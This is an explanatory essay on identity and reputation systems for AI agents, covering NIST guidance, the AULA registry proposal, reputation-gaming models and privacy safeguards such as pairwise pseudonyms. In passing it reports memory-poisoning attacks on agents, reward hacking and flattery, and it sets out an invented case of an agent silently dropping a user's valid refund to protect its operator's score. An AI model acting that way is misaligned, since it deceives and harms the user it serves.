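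Terms of service put more of the risk on customers, because customers are the ones who agreed to them. The notice about Muse accompanied a block on the agent, but a shop could go further by suspending the customer's account or keeping a list of customers whose agents broke the rules. Neither step would require a new law, and the shop could add both to the next version of its terms.

Amazon's conduct doesn't fit Koops's definition of function creep, because the company openly wanted agents to identify themselves so it could decide which to admit. The case better shows how quickly a site can go from identifying agents to restricting their access. It also shows that a site can block agents without their cooperation, since Amazon blocked Muse while complaining that Muse did not identify itself. But Amazon's employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and a signed label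 would have saved them most of that work.

### What public bodies are building

Amazon's complaint about stored login details has support from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, two of the agency's identity specialists warn that people commonly give their own passwords to agents. The service then can't tell whether the person or the agent placed an order, which makes it hard to hold either responsible. The specialists want agents to have unique identifiers and credentials "bound to and by the identity of the user or system operating the agent".

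The alternative to sharing a password is delegated access, in which a person gives a program limited permission. Many services already support this through a standard called OAuth. The shoe buyer could sign in at the shop and approve a purchase of up to 120 dollars. The shop would then give the agent a temporary token, a digital pass that works only for that purchase. Anyone who steals a simple token can use it, so NIST recommends methods that require the agent to prove it also holds a matching key. Standards under development could also narrow the permission each time one agent hands over to another.

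Delegated access works only if the shop offers it. Because Amazon refuses to admit outside agents, people who use those agents there are left with letting them use the customer's own login, which NIST's specialists consider unsafe. A shop worried mainly about passwords could issue limited tokens to any agent a customer approved. This would remove much of the security problem, but the shop would lose some control over advertising.

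NIST's specialists find consumer agents harder to handle than those inside companies. An employer can issue an identity to each agent it runs, but a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from a person. Standards for linking an agent's credentials to a consumer are at an early stage. The specialists also warn that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. If shops used the same kind of prompt to ask for more information about an agent's user, many people would probably agree to that too.

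NIST is gathering advice and examples for a project on agent identity, and in October 2026 it published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST's guidance doesn't determine which agents may enter a website, but companies and government departments often adopt the agency's recommendations even when no law requires it. A shop could therefore cite those recommendations as a reason to refuse agents without a bound identity, although the first post contains no such rule.

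#### Agents inside the intelligence agencies

In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a "common identity system" that would cover people, devices and AI agents. He was talking about government systems, although the PYMNTS headline, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), makes this sound like a plan for everyone's agents. He said that agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity, which would be the basis for deciding what the agent may do. His office planned to start testing tools in the autumn.

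The case for identifying agents is strong in government. An agent with access to secret files can do far more damage than one buying shoes, and the government agency that runs it has no privacy interest in hiding it from its own security staff. Cossa worried that agencies used to give software as little access as possible and now give AI agents all the access they need to work independently.

The plan would still create an identifier that many agencies share, which was also the aim of the 1943 executive order on Social Security numbers. Cossa did not propose requiring the same kind of ID from agents outside government, but if agencies later required it, a citizen's agent might need one to apply for a pension or request public records.

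#### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

Engineers discussed related questions in San Francisco in November 2026, at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One session was about tracing what agents do when they act under delegated authority and interact with one another. Another covered the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running instance of it. Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, describes the discussions in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026).

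Flanagan lists several reasons to identify an agent and points out that they call for different information. Sometimes a service may not need to identify the agent at all. For the shoe purchase, her reasons might lead to these requirements.

| Reason to identify the agent | What the shop needs | Does it need the buyer's name beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who pays for a mistake | A way to find the responsible person or company after a dispute | No, if the operator keeps the name |
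| Offering pages that suit software | To know that the visitor is an agent | No |
| Keeping out attacks | Proof that the request is authorised | No |
| Protecting sales and advertising | To know whose agent it is, so that the shop can refuse it or change the offer | Possibly |

A shop needs a name and address to deliver shoes, but it doesn't need them while an agent is only browsing. Knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether that software has permission. Flanagan notes that a service can confirm an agent has permission without learning who gave it.

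Agents can expose more about a person than ordinary browsing does, because their instructions contain the person's reasons and limits. With ordinary browsing, an airline might see that somebody searched for a flight. In Flanagan's example, an agent is asked to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and lets the traveller attend a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs to know about the medical condition only if it affects the seat or the service, and it doesn't need to know about the interview.

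A detailed record of delegated authority could contain all of this. Suppose the traveller's agent asks one agent to book the flight and another to arrange the hotel. If each passes on the full instructions to prove it has permission, two more companies learn about the interview. Flanagan is especially concerned that services could use the identifiers and other information that agents exchange to connect a person's activities in different areas of life. These systems are still being designed, and engineers can act on this concern, for example by having each agent pass on only the part of the permission that the next one needs.

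### AULA: one system for registration, rules and admission

The systems described so far mostly leave identification, permission and admission to different organisations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes bringing them together in an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA would register each AI system and link it to one or more identified people or companies. It would also attach rules that software can check to the registration, and test an agent's conduct against them as it acts.

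In the shoe purchase, the registry would show who is legally responsible for the agent, and an attached rule would limit the agent's spending to 120 dollars. If the agent tried to spend 150, the check could block the payment. The design also includes records of these checks and a "legal kill switch" that withdraws an agent's authority.

Blycha and colleagues want to close what they call the legal attribution gap. Existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it. Courts can settle these questions, but slowly and after the damage is done. They add that if the law made companies strictly liable for their agents, meaning liable even without fault, companies would need a practical way to trace and insure the risk. A person who lost their savings because of an agent would be better off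 if the defendant were registered rather than anonymous.

The proposal would use registration for much more than finding a defendant. One part discusses registration as a condition of taking part in the economy, and another explains why organisations should admit only registered agents. An agent removed from the registry would be shut out of every organisation that followed this rule. A refusal by Amazon has a much narrower effect, because the customer can still send the agent to another shop.

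The records could also become a history of violations. An attempt to spend 150 dollars instead of 120 might be a harmless mistake that the system stopped, but the record could make the agent or its owner look unreliable. If organisations shared these records, an insurer could raise the owner's premium and a bank could refuse the agent, even though nobody had lost money. Nobody has documented such uses of AULA, which is a proposed architecture, not an established public registry.

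Many of these uses would be hard to call function creep, because the proposal, like the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers a very wide range of purposes from the start, including corporate compliance, property rights, accounting and defence. If a registry were limited to naming the person responsible for an agent, the public would have a much clearer basis for objecting to its use for insurance.

Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, as an example of the harm automated decisions can do without adequate legal control. The government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and used the result to claim that they had been overpaid benefits. Many had worked for only part of the year and owed nothing. The case supports legal checks on automated systems, but the government itself ran this one, using records collected for tax. AULA's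 designers list the governance of the registry and practical testing of the architecture among their open questions.

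## How a score for an agent comes to govern the agent and its user

AULA would tie every agent to a legally responsible person or company, while ERC-8004 lets an owner give a badly rated agent a new number for a small fee. The second design's weakness creates demand for something like the first. The argument that ratings of agents will come to control the people who use them has five steps:

1. A reputation score punishes as well as informs.
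2. The punishment works only if the rated party keeps its name, so replacing the name has to be costly.
3. An AI agent's name is cheap to replace, and its operator can change everything behind the name.
4. Designers therefore tie the name to a person, and the score follows that person.
5. Operators adjust their agents to protect the score, even at the user's expense.

Theory and experience from online markets support the first two steps, and the third describes how agents work now. The last two are mostly predictions.

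### Reputation as information and as punishment

A rating helps customers choose, so anyone with a bad rating loses business. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes reputation systems as both informing people and enforcing norms. It cites research in which eBay sellers with strong records could charge more, and Uber's practice of removing drivers with low average ratings. Other sellers and drivers see these consequences and take more care.

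A rating can penalize an agent even when the rater doesn't intend it to. A shop that gives a translation agent a low score may only want to warn other shops that the agent's French is poor, but if those shops act on the warning, the agent gets less work. It is therefore hard to remove the penalty without losing the information.

Biologists have a rule for when this kind of penalty is enough to keep strangers cooperating. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, lists indirect reciprocity as one of five ways in which cooperation can evolve. It means that people help those who have a reputation for helping others. Hu and colleagues give the condition for it to last as

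q > c / b

where c is what it costs to help someone, b is what the help is worth to the person who receives it, and q is the probability that the helper knows that person's reputation.

Suppose agents can share price data with one another. Sharing costs an agent $2, and the data are worth $10 to the agent that receives them, so the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b, is 0.2. An agent that always shares gets $10 and pays $2 in each round, for a net gain of $8. An agent that never shares saves the $2 but gets data only from agents that don't have its record.

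| Chance that others know its record (q) | Average gain from never sharing | Gain from sharing | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $4 | $8 | Sharing |
| 20% | $8 | $8 | Neither |
| 10% | $9 | $8 | Never sharing |

A public registry lets anyone look up any agent, but it helps with this problem only if the record describes the agent that is now asking for data. If the agent took a new name yesterday, there is no record to find, and if its operator replaced the model, the record describes different software. The useful value of q could therefore be below 20 percent even if every agent in the registry had a rating.

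### The cost of cheap pseudonyms

In the 1990s a woman joined an online group for people with eating disorders and described an abusive boyfriend. When the members discovered that she had invented her story, they drove her out, and she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then another group. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, use her case to show how easily people can shed a bad reputation online, and then work out how much cooperation is possible when anyone can change names freely.

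In their model, a large number of players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets one point, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets two points, and the partner loses one. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave, and the same number of newcomers arrive.

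When names are permanent, almost everyone cooperates because players can punish a cheat in the next round. If new names are free, a cheat can take the extra point and return as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single act of cheating. In theory, that would deter everyone, but one malicious player or one typing mistake would then ruin the whole market.

The players therefore have to make it unpleasant to start again. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have a record of their own. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They proved that no other stable arrangement does much better when the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. The share of the possible gains that the players lose is

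α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the loss is 0.1/1.9, or about 5 percent. If a fifth are replaced, it is about 11 percent. The average loss is modest, but much of it falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

Friedman and Resnick found similar customs in real markets. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, while they shipped to established buyers at once. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would reciprocate. A marketplace could treat new agents the same way, by paying them less or making them work before they are paid. If an operator gave its agent a new identifier for every purchase to protect customers' privacy, the agent would look like a newcomer every time. The proof doesn't cover identifiers that change so often, but shops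 would have even less reason to trust such an agent.

An entry fee would also make names costly, but a fee high enough to stop a rich cheat from buying a new name could keep poorer people out.

Friedman and Resnick preferred a third solution, in which a trusted intermediary gives each person a single identifier for life in each "social arena", such as an auction site. The identifier doesn't reveal the person's name, and with the right cryptography even the intermediary can't tell who holds which one. Someone who was thrown out couldn't return with another trusted identifier, so the others could treat newcomers well. People stay anonymous, but the intermediary has to check who each applicant is to enforce the limit of one identifier per person.

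### When an agent profits by abandoning its name

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players gain one point from cheating whether they are new or well established. In real markets, a seller with a good reputation handles more money and so can steal more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this problem for AI agents in *Tempting the Agent*.

In the model, an agent earns a fee on the money it handles for as long as it stays honest. At any time it can instead take a share of that money, abandon its name and start again under a new one. In practice the profit goes to whoever controls the agent. In the simplest version, where reputation changes very slowly and the agent has put down no deposit, abandoning the name pays if

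θv − k + N > fv / (1 − β)

- v is the amount of money the agent handles in each round.
- θ (theta) is the share of it that the agent can steal.
- k is the cost of starting again.
- N is the present value of the business the agent will do under its new name.
- f is the fee for honest work, as a share of the money handled.
- β (beta) is what a dollar in the next round is worth today.

The right-hand side is the total value of the honest fees from this round and all later ones. Gatta and colleagues assume in their standard case that the agent can steal 70 percent and earns a fee of 6 percent. The table shows their figures in dollars, assuming that an agent can handle at most $1,000 a round. Starting again costs $50, and a new name brings in only $10 of business a round.

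| Money handled each round | Value today of $1 next round | Staying honest is worth | Stealing and starting again is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.90 | $120 | $95 |
| $1,000 | $0.90 | $600 | $655 |
| $1,000 | $0.95 | $1,200 | $661 |

In the first two rows, only the agent with more business steals. The switch from honesty to stealing comes at about $446 a round. A better reputation makes stealing more tempting whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β). In these rows, θ is 0.7 and f/(1 − β) is 0.6. In the last row, future fees are worth more and the result reverses. Gatta and colleagues suggest that β is higher where customers arrive more often, so a busy agent has more reason to stay honest than one that gets a large job twice a year.

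A high score can also make an honest agent less careful. In the model, the agent's best level of effort falls as its score rises, because it has less to gain from raising the score further. Requiring a deposit makes theft less profitable but ties up honest agents' money, so they spend less on quality.

These results come from mathematics and simulations, not from observing real agents, and few agents on ERC-8004 handle enough money yet for the calculation to matter. The model also assumes that somebody does the calculation. It still gives a good reason not to entrust an agent with unlimited money just because it has a high score.

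### Why agents lack a lasting identity

Gatta and colleagues treat the agent as one party that may or may not keep its name. Hu and colleagues give four reasons to doubt that there is a single party behind the name.

An agent has no fixed boundary. Its operator can replace its model, instructions, tools or memory separately without changing its name. According to a 2025 index of agents, most of the products it covered ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many differed only in how their makers had set them up. One name can also hide several agents that pass work to one another.

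An agent's character can also change. Giving a model a different persona in its instructions may make it behave very differently, and one study that Hu and colleagues cite found that doing so could increase toxic output up to sixfold. Some long conversations, such as those that resemble therapy, make a model drift from its usual behaviour even when its instructions stay the same.

Punishment has no lasting effect on an agent, because a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay fixed while people use it. An operator could record in an agent's memory that it had been punished for overcharging, and the agent might then produce apologies and promises, but clearing the memory would remove the effect. Outsiders can tamper with memory too. In one test, attackers planted false memories in agents just by sending them queries, and succeeded 98.2 percent of the time.

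Agents are also easy to copy, so an operator can replace a punished agent with an identical one in seconds. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that no useful reputation system can be immune to fake identities if it treats all participants alike. A system therefore has to give some participants' ratings more weight than others', for instance because it knows who they are.

The reasons differ in strength. An agent's inability to learn from a penalty matters only if the penalty is meant to change the agent's behavior directly. An operator who loses customers can still learn and fix the agent. Copying and silent changes are harder problems to solve because they make the information less reliable as well as the punishment less effective.

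#### The container and the configuration

Hu and colleagues use the term "container" for the name, account or address that people rate. The configuration is the model, instructions, tools and memory that determine what the agent does. Ratings attach to the container, so they stay the same when the operator changes the configuration.

Chan and colleagues compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number. Hu and colleagues reply that modifying an aircraft leaves physical traces and requires a new certification, while an operator can change an agent without anyone noticing.

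A dishonest operator could exploit the gap by having an agent complete thousands of tiny jobs within hours to build up a record, then cheat on one large job. Someone could also copy a trusted agent's behaviour and sell a modified version that benefits from the resemblance. An attacker who hijacked a well-rated agent would gain its customers' trust.

The title *Dissociative Identity* refers to a psychiatric disorder in which a person has two or more distinct personality states, with memory gaps between them. Courts have never agreed on whom to hold responsible when such a person commits a crime. One approach holds the body accountable, whichever personality was in control. The comparison adds little to the technical argument, but it illustrates that designers must find something else to hold responsible because an agent has no body.

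#### Objections to the argument

Hu and colleagues answer several objections, of which these bear most directly on ratings.

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Companies have no bodies, yet reputation works for them. | The people behind a company can lose money, their jobs or their freedom. |
| Reviews work in online shops. | Manufacturers are liable for defects, and their products don't change silently. |
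| AI models are becoming safer and more consistent. | Consistency belongs to one configuration, which the operator can replace. |
| Future agents will learn from experience. | They might remember penalties, but their behaviour would also keep changing, so old ratings would predict less. |
| People change too. | Nobody can copy a person, reset them or secretly put someone else in their place. |

The objection about companies is stronger than the reply makes it seem. A restaurant can replace its chef and whole menu, and customers can still learn something from its rating, because the owner profits from the name and has a reason to protect it. An operator who earns a living from a well-rated agent has the same reason to protect the agent's name. When Hu and colleagues say that a company's reputation works through the people behind it, they accept that a name can carry a reputation if someone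 stands to lose when that reputation declines.

The paper also discusses RepuNet, a reputation system that worked among simulated agents, and attributes its success to lasting identities, stable configurations and the absence of attackers. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that reputation can work for agents under the right conditions. The paper's evidence gives stronger support to the claim that ratings alone can't discipline an agent than to its larger claim that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents.

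### The first route to control: the score moves to a person

If someone has to be accountable for the agent, the obvious candidates are its operator and its user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, includes "at most one root credential per human principal" among its basic controls. A root credential is a master proof of identity to which a person's agents can be linked. The framework would also make each agent's link to its principal visible enough for others to tell when several agents share a principal.

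The framework recommends this as a defence against Sybil attacks, which are a real problem. Researchers looked for the people behind more than 1.5 million accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could find only about 17,000, or one person for nearly 90 accounts. With root credentials, a reputation system could ignore praise that an owner's agents gave one another.

The framework has to group agents by owner so that it can discount praise from agents with the same owner. This use is narrow, and the framework doesn't propose to rate people, but anyone who can see the groups can also add up the complaints against each owner's agents.

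Suppose a woman uses one agent for shopping and another to look for a flat. The shopping agent's operator releases a faulty update, and the agent cancels a dozen orders after the shops have sent them. If the two agents have unrelated names, a letting website will find no complaints against the one looking for a flat. But if both are bound to her root credential, the website may find a dozen complaints against her and rank her application last. The complaints will stay on her record even if she switches to a better shopping agent.

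No such system is known to exist for agents. According to the framework, no reputation system in use has the identity infrastructure it would need, and nobody has the authority to issue credentials for the open internet. But people have responded to deception in this way before. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies, with about 400 members, in which a girl who said she was 15 deceived the others for months. Afterwards, the members agreed to give a coordinator information proving they were parents of premature babies. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

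#### How far the penalty has to reach

The figures from *Tempting the Agent* suggest why a penalty might spread beyond the market where someone cheated. In the case where the agent handles $1,000 a round, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents today. If the agent's owner has a root credential, the marketplace can ban the owner for life and not just the agent. Even that ban wouldn't be enough to deter theft, because the owner could steal $700 and lose honest business worth only $600.

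A penalty deters the theft only if it takes something else worth more than $100 from the owner. That could be a deposit, the amount of a court judgment, or access to other services, such as the shops where the owner buys things for personal use. Sharing a list of banned owners might cost a marketplace less than suing them, so it would have a reason to choose the penalty that affects their lives most broadly. This extension of the model is a prediction, and it depends on the marketplace being allowed to share the list.

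Friedman and Resnick anticipated the conflict in 2001. They wrote that a broader arena makes people more accountable, partly because "a bad reputation follows an individual to more places", but it also links activities that people want to keep apart. A member of Alcoholics Anonymous may not want their support-group comments linked to their comments elsewhere, and a seller of sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same pseudonym. They expected people to choose narrow arenas for sensitive matters. A root credential that every service could recognise would be their most extreme case, a single identifier for the whole internet.

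Designers could derive a different identifier from the root credential for each market. They would then have to let services see which agents share an owner within a market but not across markets. The framework's short description of the control doesn't include that limit.

#### Doubts about punishing operators

Hu and colleagues don't think moving the penalty to people will work for long, and they describe three stages. In the first, which is today's, most agents run on services with an identifiable operator, who can bear the consequences. In the second, agents hand more work to other agents, and the person at the start of the chain takes the blame for events they barely understood or controlled. Hu and colleagues call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the third, there is nobody to punish, because another agent created the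 agent or its owner abandoned it while it was still running.

The second stage raises a serious objection to personal scores. In the example of the cancelled orders, the user didn't write the update and had no way to test it. Lowering her score would teach her to avoid that operator, but lowering the operator's score would do so faster and more fairly.

The third stage is harder to judge. Hu and colleagues say that a few agents on blockchains already control their own money. They also say that the web is moving towards the second and third stages, which is a forecast. If it is right, the case for binding is weaker as a punishment but stronger as a condition of entry. A shop that can't punish an ownerless agent can still refuse every agent without a root credential, including agents belonging to people who don't want one or can't get one.

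*How to Count AIs* proposes a legal remedy called the "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and go to court in its own name, so people harmed by its agents could sue it. Hu and colleagues welcome this as a way to keep a responsible owner, but point out that it changes who is liable without making the agent itself sensitive to its reputation.

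### The second route to control: agents protect their scores

A score can also affect users who never lose access to anything. If shops admit only agents with good scores, operators have a reason to make their agents avoid whatever lowers a score, which may include actions in the user's interest.

Here is an invented example. An agent buys a lamp, which arrives broken, and the user is entitled to a refund of $40. The shop shares its records with others, and their common score treats every refund claim as a bad sign. The agent's software estimates that making the claim would lower the chance of keeping access to these shops by five percentage points, from 95 to 90 percent. The access is worth $1,000. The expected loss from claiming is

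0.05 × $1,000 = $50

The expected loss is more than the refund, so the agent drops a valid claim. It would also drop any other claim below $50. If the claim lowered the chance by only three points, the expected loss would be $30 and the agent would ask for the refund.

Whether the agent has served its user depends on who would lose the access.

| Who would lose the access | What the user gains or loses by claiming | What the operator gains or loses by claiming |
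|---|---|---|
| The user | $40 − $50 = a loss of $10 | Nothing |
| The operator | A gain of $40 | A loss of $50 |

In the first case the agent has made the better choice for the user, given how the shops calculate the score. The shops are at fault, because they penalize the use of a legal right. In the second case the agent has given up the user's money to protect the operator's business. That could easily happen if the score belongs to the operator and covers thousands of customers, since one customer's claim would put everyone's access at risk. Either way, the user may never learn that the agent dropped a claim.

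An agent can come to behave like this without being instructed to. An operator might test one version that claims every refund and another that skips the small ones, find that shops block the second version less often, and keep it. Hu and colleagues describe a similar effect in training, called reward hacking, in which a system learns to improve its score instead of the behaviour the score is meant to reflect. Models trained on people's preferences, for example, learn to flatter users although nobody set out to teach them to.

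There is no documented case of an agent giving up a refund to protect its score, but people on eBay have behaved similarly. Friedman and Resnick mention a buyer whose purchase went wrong by accident. The seller sent him a cheque for more than he had paid and asked him not to leave a negative comment. Buyers and sellers also held back deserved complaints because they feared a bad rating in return, and eBay's founder urged them to speak up.

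The overpaid buyer benefited from the seller's concern for his reputation. Letting customers rate sellers is useful mainly because sellers who fear a bad rating treat customers better. When shops rate customers' agents, the pressure is on the agents instead. A shop that lowers an agent's score after a refund claim also saves money whenever an agent protects its score by not claiming a refund.

Much therefore depends on what counts against an agent. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that cooperation through reputation needs an assessment rule, which sets how each action changes the actor's reputation. A rule that counted only false claims would have left the user with the broken lamp free to ask for the $40. But to apply that rule, a shop would have to investigate each claim, while it can count all claims automatically.

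Agents that avoid making complaints would also make other ratings less accurate. If they stopped reporting broken lamps, the shop's rating would rise and more people would buy from it. The Australian framework warns of a related bias, in which language models give praise too much weight and criticism too little when they summarise what others have said about an agent. It concludes that reputation systems must encourage negative reports, which would be difficult if agents risked losing their own access by making them.

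### Who is harmed by a score for software

One could defend agent scores by arguing that software can't suffer from them. Hu and colleagues similarly defend the monitoring they would use instead of reputation, arguing that agents have no privacy interests "in the relevant sense" and that monitors would check whether an agent keeps to its declared limits without examining its conversations with people.

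This is convincing for an agent that a company is testing with invented customers, but a personal agent's record shows what a real person wanted. A list of the shops, clinics and letting agencies it contacted reveals a good deal about its user, even without the conversations. A refusal also affects the user, who doesn't get the shoes they wanted if a shop turns the agent away.

Supporters of binding can reply that accountability is meant to reach a person. Courts can't always do this, because suing over a small loss costs too much. If a man sends out an agent that cheats a thousand shops of five dollars each, no shop will sue him, and a shared score might be the only penalty he faces. This is a good argument for some record of proven fraud that follows the person responsible.

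That argument is weaker for a general score. A court looks at a particular loss, hears the defendant and sets an amount, and the matter normally ends when the defendant pays. A score can add up complaints that nobody has examined, and other businesses can keep using it for years. The penalty can be unrelated to the harm. The user with the broken lamp had harmed no one but still faced an expected loss of $50 for asking for $40.

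Personal liability also doesn't require a public score. If the operator kept the user's name and disclosed it only after a dispute, a court could decide who had caused the loss. The court might well hold the operator liable for the orders that the faulty update cancelled, whereas a score bound to the user's credential would count them against her.

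## Safeguards against function creep and how well they hold

A court can hold someone liable for an agent's fraud only if a record connects the agent to a person, and others will find uses for that record. Suppose 40 people each pay an agent $90 for concert tickets that never arrive. A fraud investigator needs to know who sent the agent. A home insurer would like to check whether its applicants' agents have complaints against them. The safeguards should give the investigator, but not the insurer, access to the record.

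Engineers can make the record hard to obtain or interpret, and legislators can forbid the insurer to use it. The technical safeguards for agents are mostly proposals and prototypes. The legal ones have a longer history, which isn't very encouraging.

### Pairwise pseudonyms

In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators met to plan infrastructure for agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the ID system they designed in AI Frontiers, a publication funded by the Center for AI Safety. It uses pairwise pseudonyms, and in the ticket case it would work roughly like this:

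1. The ticket seller registers his agent with an independent registry, which records that he is its principal.
2. The agent gets a different identifier for each party it deals with. One buyer might know it as K71 and another as P08.
3. A buyer's software can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile, such as what the agent may do.
4. When the tickets don't arrive, the buyer asks the registry to trace the identifier to a person.

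Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be traced to the owner. A pairwise pseudonym hides more, because it is different for each party the agent deals with, while a car's plate stays the same. An insurer that bought complaint files from several marketplaces couldn't tell from the identifiers that K71 and P08 belonged to the same agent. Buyers couldn't use the identifiers to warn one another about the agent either.

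#### Who can learn the name

Hadfield and colleagues describe two rules for tracing an agent to its principal. Under the looser rule, the other party to a deal or a third party can send requests to the registry "as necessary". They don't explain who decides what is necessary, and an insurer could argue that it needs the principal's name to price a policy. Under the stricter rule, a neutral third party holds the sensitive data in escrow and discloses it only through due process of law, after the agent has caused harm. The stricter rule would prevent the insurer from getting the name for pricing, but Hadfield and colleagues present escrow only as a possible addition to the system.

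Shops could also get around both rules by refusing to serve agents that withhold their principal's identity. The plan makes that identity a standard part of an agent's profile, and an agent might have to reveal it before moving a large sum. If most shops also required it, even for a pair of shoes, the pseudonym would protect very few people.

*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) sets a higher standard for identifiers in general. The issuer shouldn't be able to see where people use them, and a shop shouldn't be able to link two visits unless the customer agrees. The paper also warns that AI makes it easier to connect separate identifiers to a permanent one. For instance, two shops that deliver to the same address can usually work out that they have the same customer without a shared identifier.

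The registry is the other weak point because it holds everyone's name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns China's national identity layer for agents, disputes the industry's assumption that accountability requires revealing who is behind an agent. It proposes splitting the information that links an agent to whoever is behind it. For example, one organisation might know which account a pseudonym belongs to, and another who owns the account. Neither could unmask anyone alone, but a government that controlled both could combine their records.

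*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach. It joins an agent's identities in different fields, such as finance and supply chains, into one "total identity" and then limits what each party sees. This makes investigations easier, but anyone who gained access to the whole record would find the identities already linked.

### Identities that expire with each task

An agent that gets a new name for every task can't build up a long history under one name. *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, describes how an organisation could arrange this. A coordinating program checks that the expected model is running in an approved environment, then issues a credential that states whom the agent acts for and what it may do. In the post's example, the credential lets the agent sign documents and read a calendar for 30 minutes. It then expires,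 and the next task needs a new one.

The blog is mainly concerned with security, and a thief can do little with a credential that expires within the hour. But such a short life also rules out reputation, since the agent would always be a newcomer. The ticket seller could cheat each buyer under a different name.

A credential can expire while records of it remain. The sample identity in the Unmitigated Risk post contains the company's name, the user's name and a session number. The session number changes each time but the user is always "alice", so a shop that kept her old credentials could still group them. A new random name for each session would prevent this, if the organisation kept the link to Alice only in its own log. Somebody would need to keep that link because, under the post's proposal, a document's recipient should be able to trace it back to the user who authorised it.

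A reader of the post, Mark Novak, pointed out that the service certifying all these credentials would have to be available almost constantly. It would also see each task begin, so a long history could build up there instead.

### Records for one type of task

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes dividing an agent's reputation by type of work. The agent has a separate "reputation card" for each type, which records its success rate, how recent the work is and how strictly the work was checked. In the paper's example, a client has to choose between two agents for a security audit of a program that handles $10 million.

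| Agent | Debugging | Security audits |
|---|---|---|
| α | 500 tasks, 92% successful, checked by automated tests | 10 tasks, checked by automated scanners |
| β | 50 tasks, 88% successful | 30 tasks, 85% successful, checked by human experts |

With a single score, α would probably rank higher because it has done far more work. Under the proposed system, the client ignores the debugging records and prefers β, because more of β's audits passed a stricter check. The client could still hire α but ask for a larger deposit.

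Separate cards are meant to stop a record in one activity from being used to judge an agent in an unrelated one, as happened when employers judged cashiers by their unpaid debts. But they also let a dishonest agent move from debugging to translation and start with a blank card. Honest newcomers have to prove themselves again in every field, a problem Chishti and colleagues list as unsolved.

The separation is also only a rule about how clients should read the cards. An insurer with access to all of them could add them up. The framework is even designed to give agents with better cards more access to data and tools, so more depends on each score even though it measures something narrower. Chishti and colleagues present only a concept and haven't tested whether it would help clients choose better agents.

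### Limits on the money at risk

AgentValve, the payment system that Zhang and colleagues designed, limits how much money a false reputation can cost. Each agent extends trust to others in fixed amounts, and a buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of these trust links with enough unused capacity. The payment reserves that capacity, which is released if the buyer is satisfied and permanently lost if the buyer complains. A satisfied buyer also gains a direct link to the seller worth the amount paid.

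Suppose honest agents have two links to a fraudster, each worth $10. The fraudster creates four more identities, and they trust one another for $1,000 each. Every payment from an honest agent must still cross one of the two original links, so honest agents cannot have more than $20 at risk at once. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at its limit. Under two simpler rules that added up everyone's ratings or reported sales, 10,000 identities put 10,000 times as much at risk.

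A cap like this could prevent function creep indirectly. If an agent can steal only $20, losing its place in the market may be punishment enough, so the marketplace has less reason to ask for the owner's name.

The cap also blocks honest trade. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from about six months of Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments, none larger than about $12. Even under the most permissive settings they reported, only half the payments went through, and 44 had no route that could have carried the money. In larger simulated markets with more links, nearly all payments went through under the same settings. Approving a common payment costs roughly 4 to 21 cents, which is little for a $90 ticket but far too much for a job worth a few cents.

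The limit applies only at any one moment, so if buyers don't report a fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the fraudster can repeat it. AgentValve also doesn't keep the insurer out, because its network of links is public and anyone can see which agents paid one another and which links shrank after a complaint.

### Closed lists of permitted uses

A closed list states every permitted use of a record and forbids all others. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's list was broad enough to let employers use credit reports, but a list for an agent registry could be much shorter. It might allow records to be used only to confirm that a registration is valid, trace an agent after a reported loss, or audit the registry for errors and bias.

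Each entry should name a decision, not an institution. Otherwise the stated purpose can be too broad, as Emanuilov, Fantin and colleagues (2020) describe in the *Artificial Intelligence Collection* for software that predicts crime. A European advisory body on data protection had said that "law enforcement" is too broad to count as one purpose, but authorities often treat any law enforcement aim as good enough, and the data that police analyse has grown to include utility bills and delivery orders.

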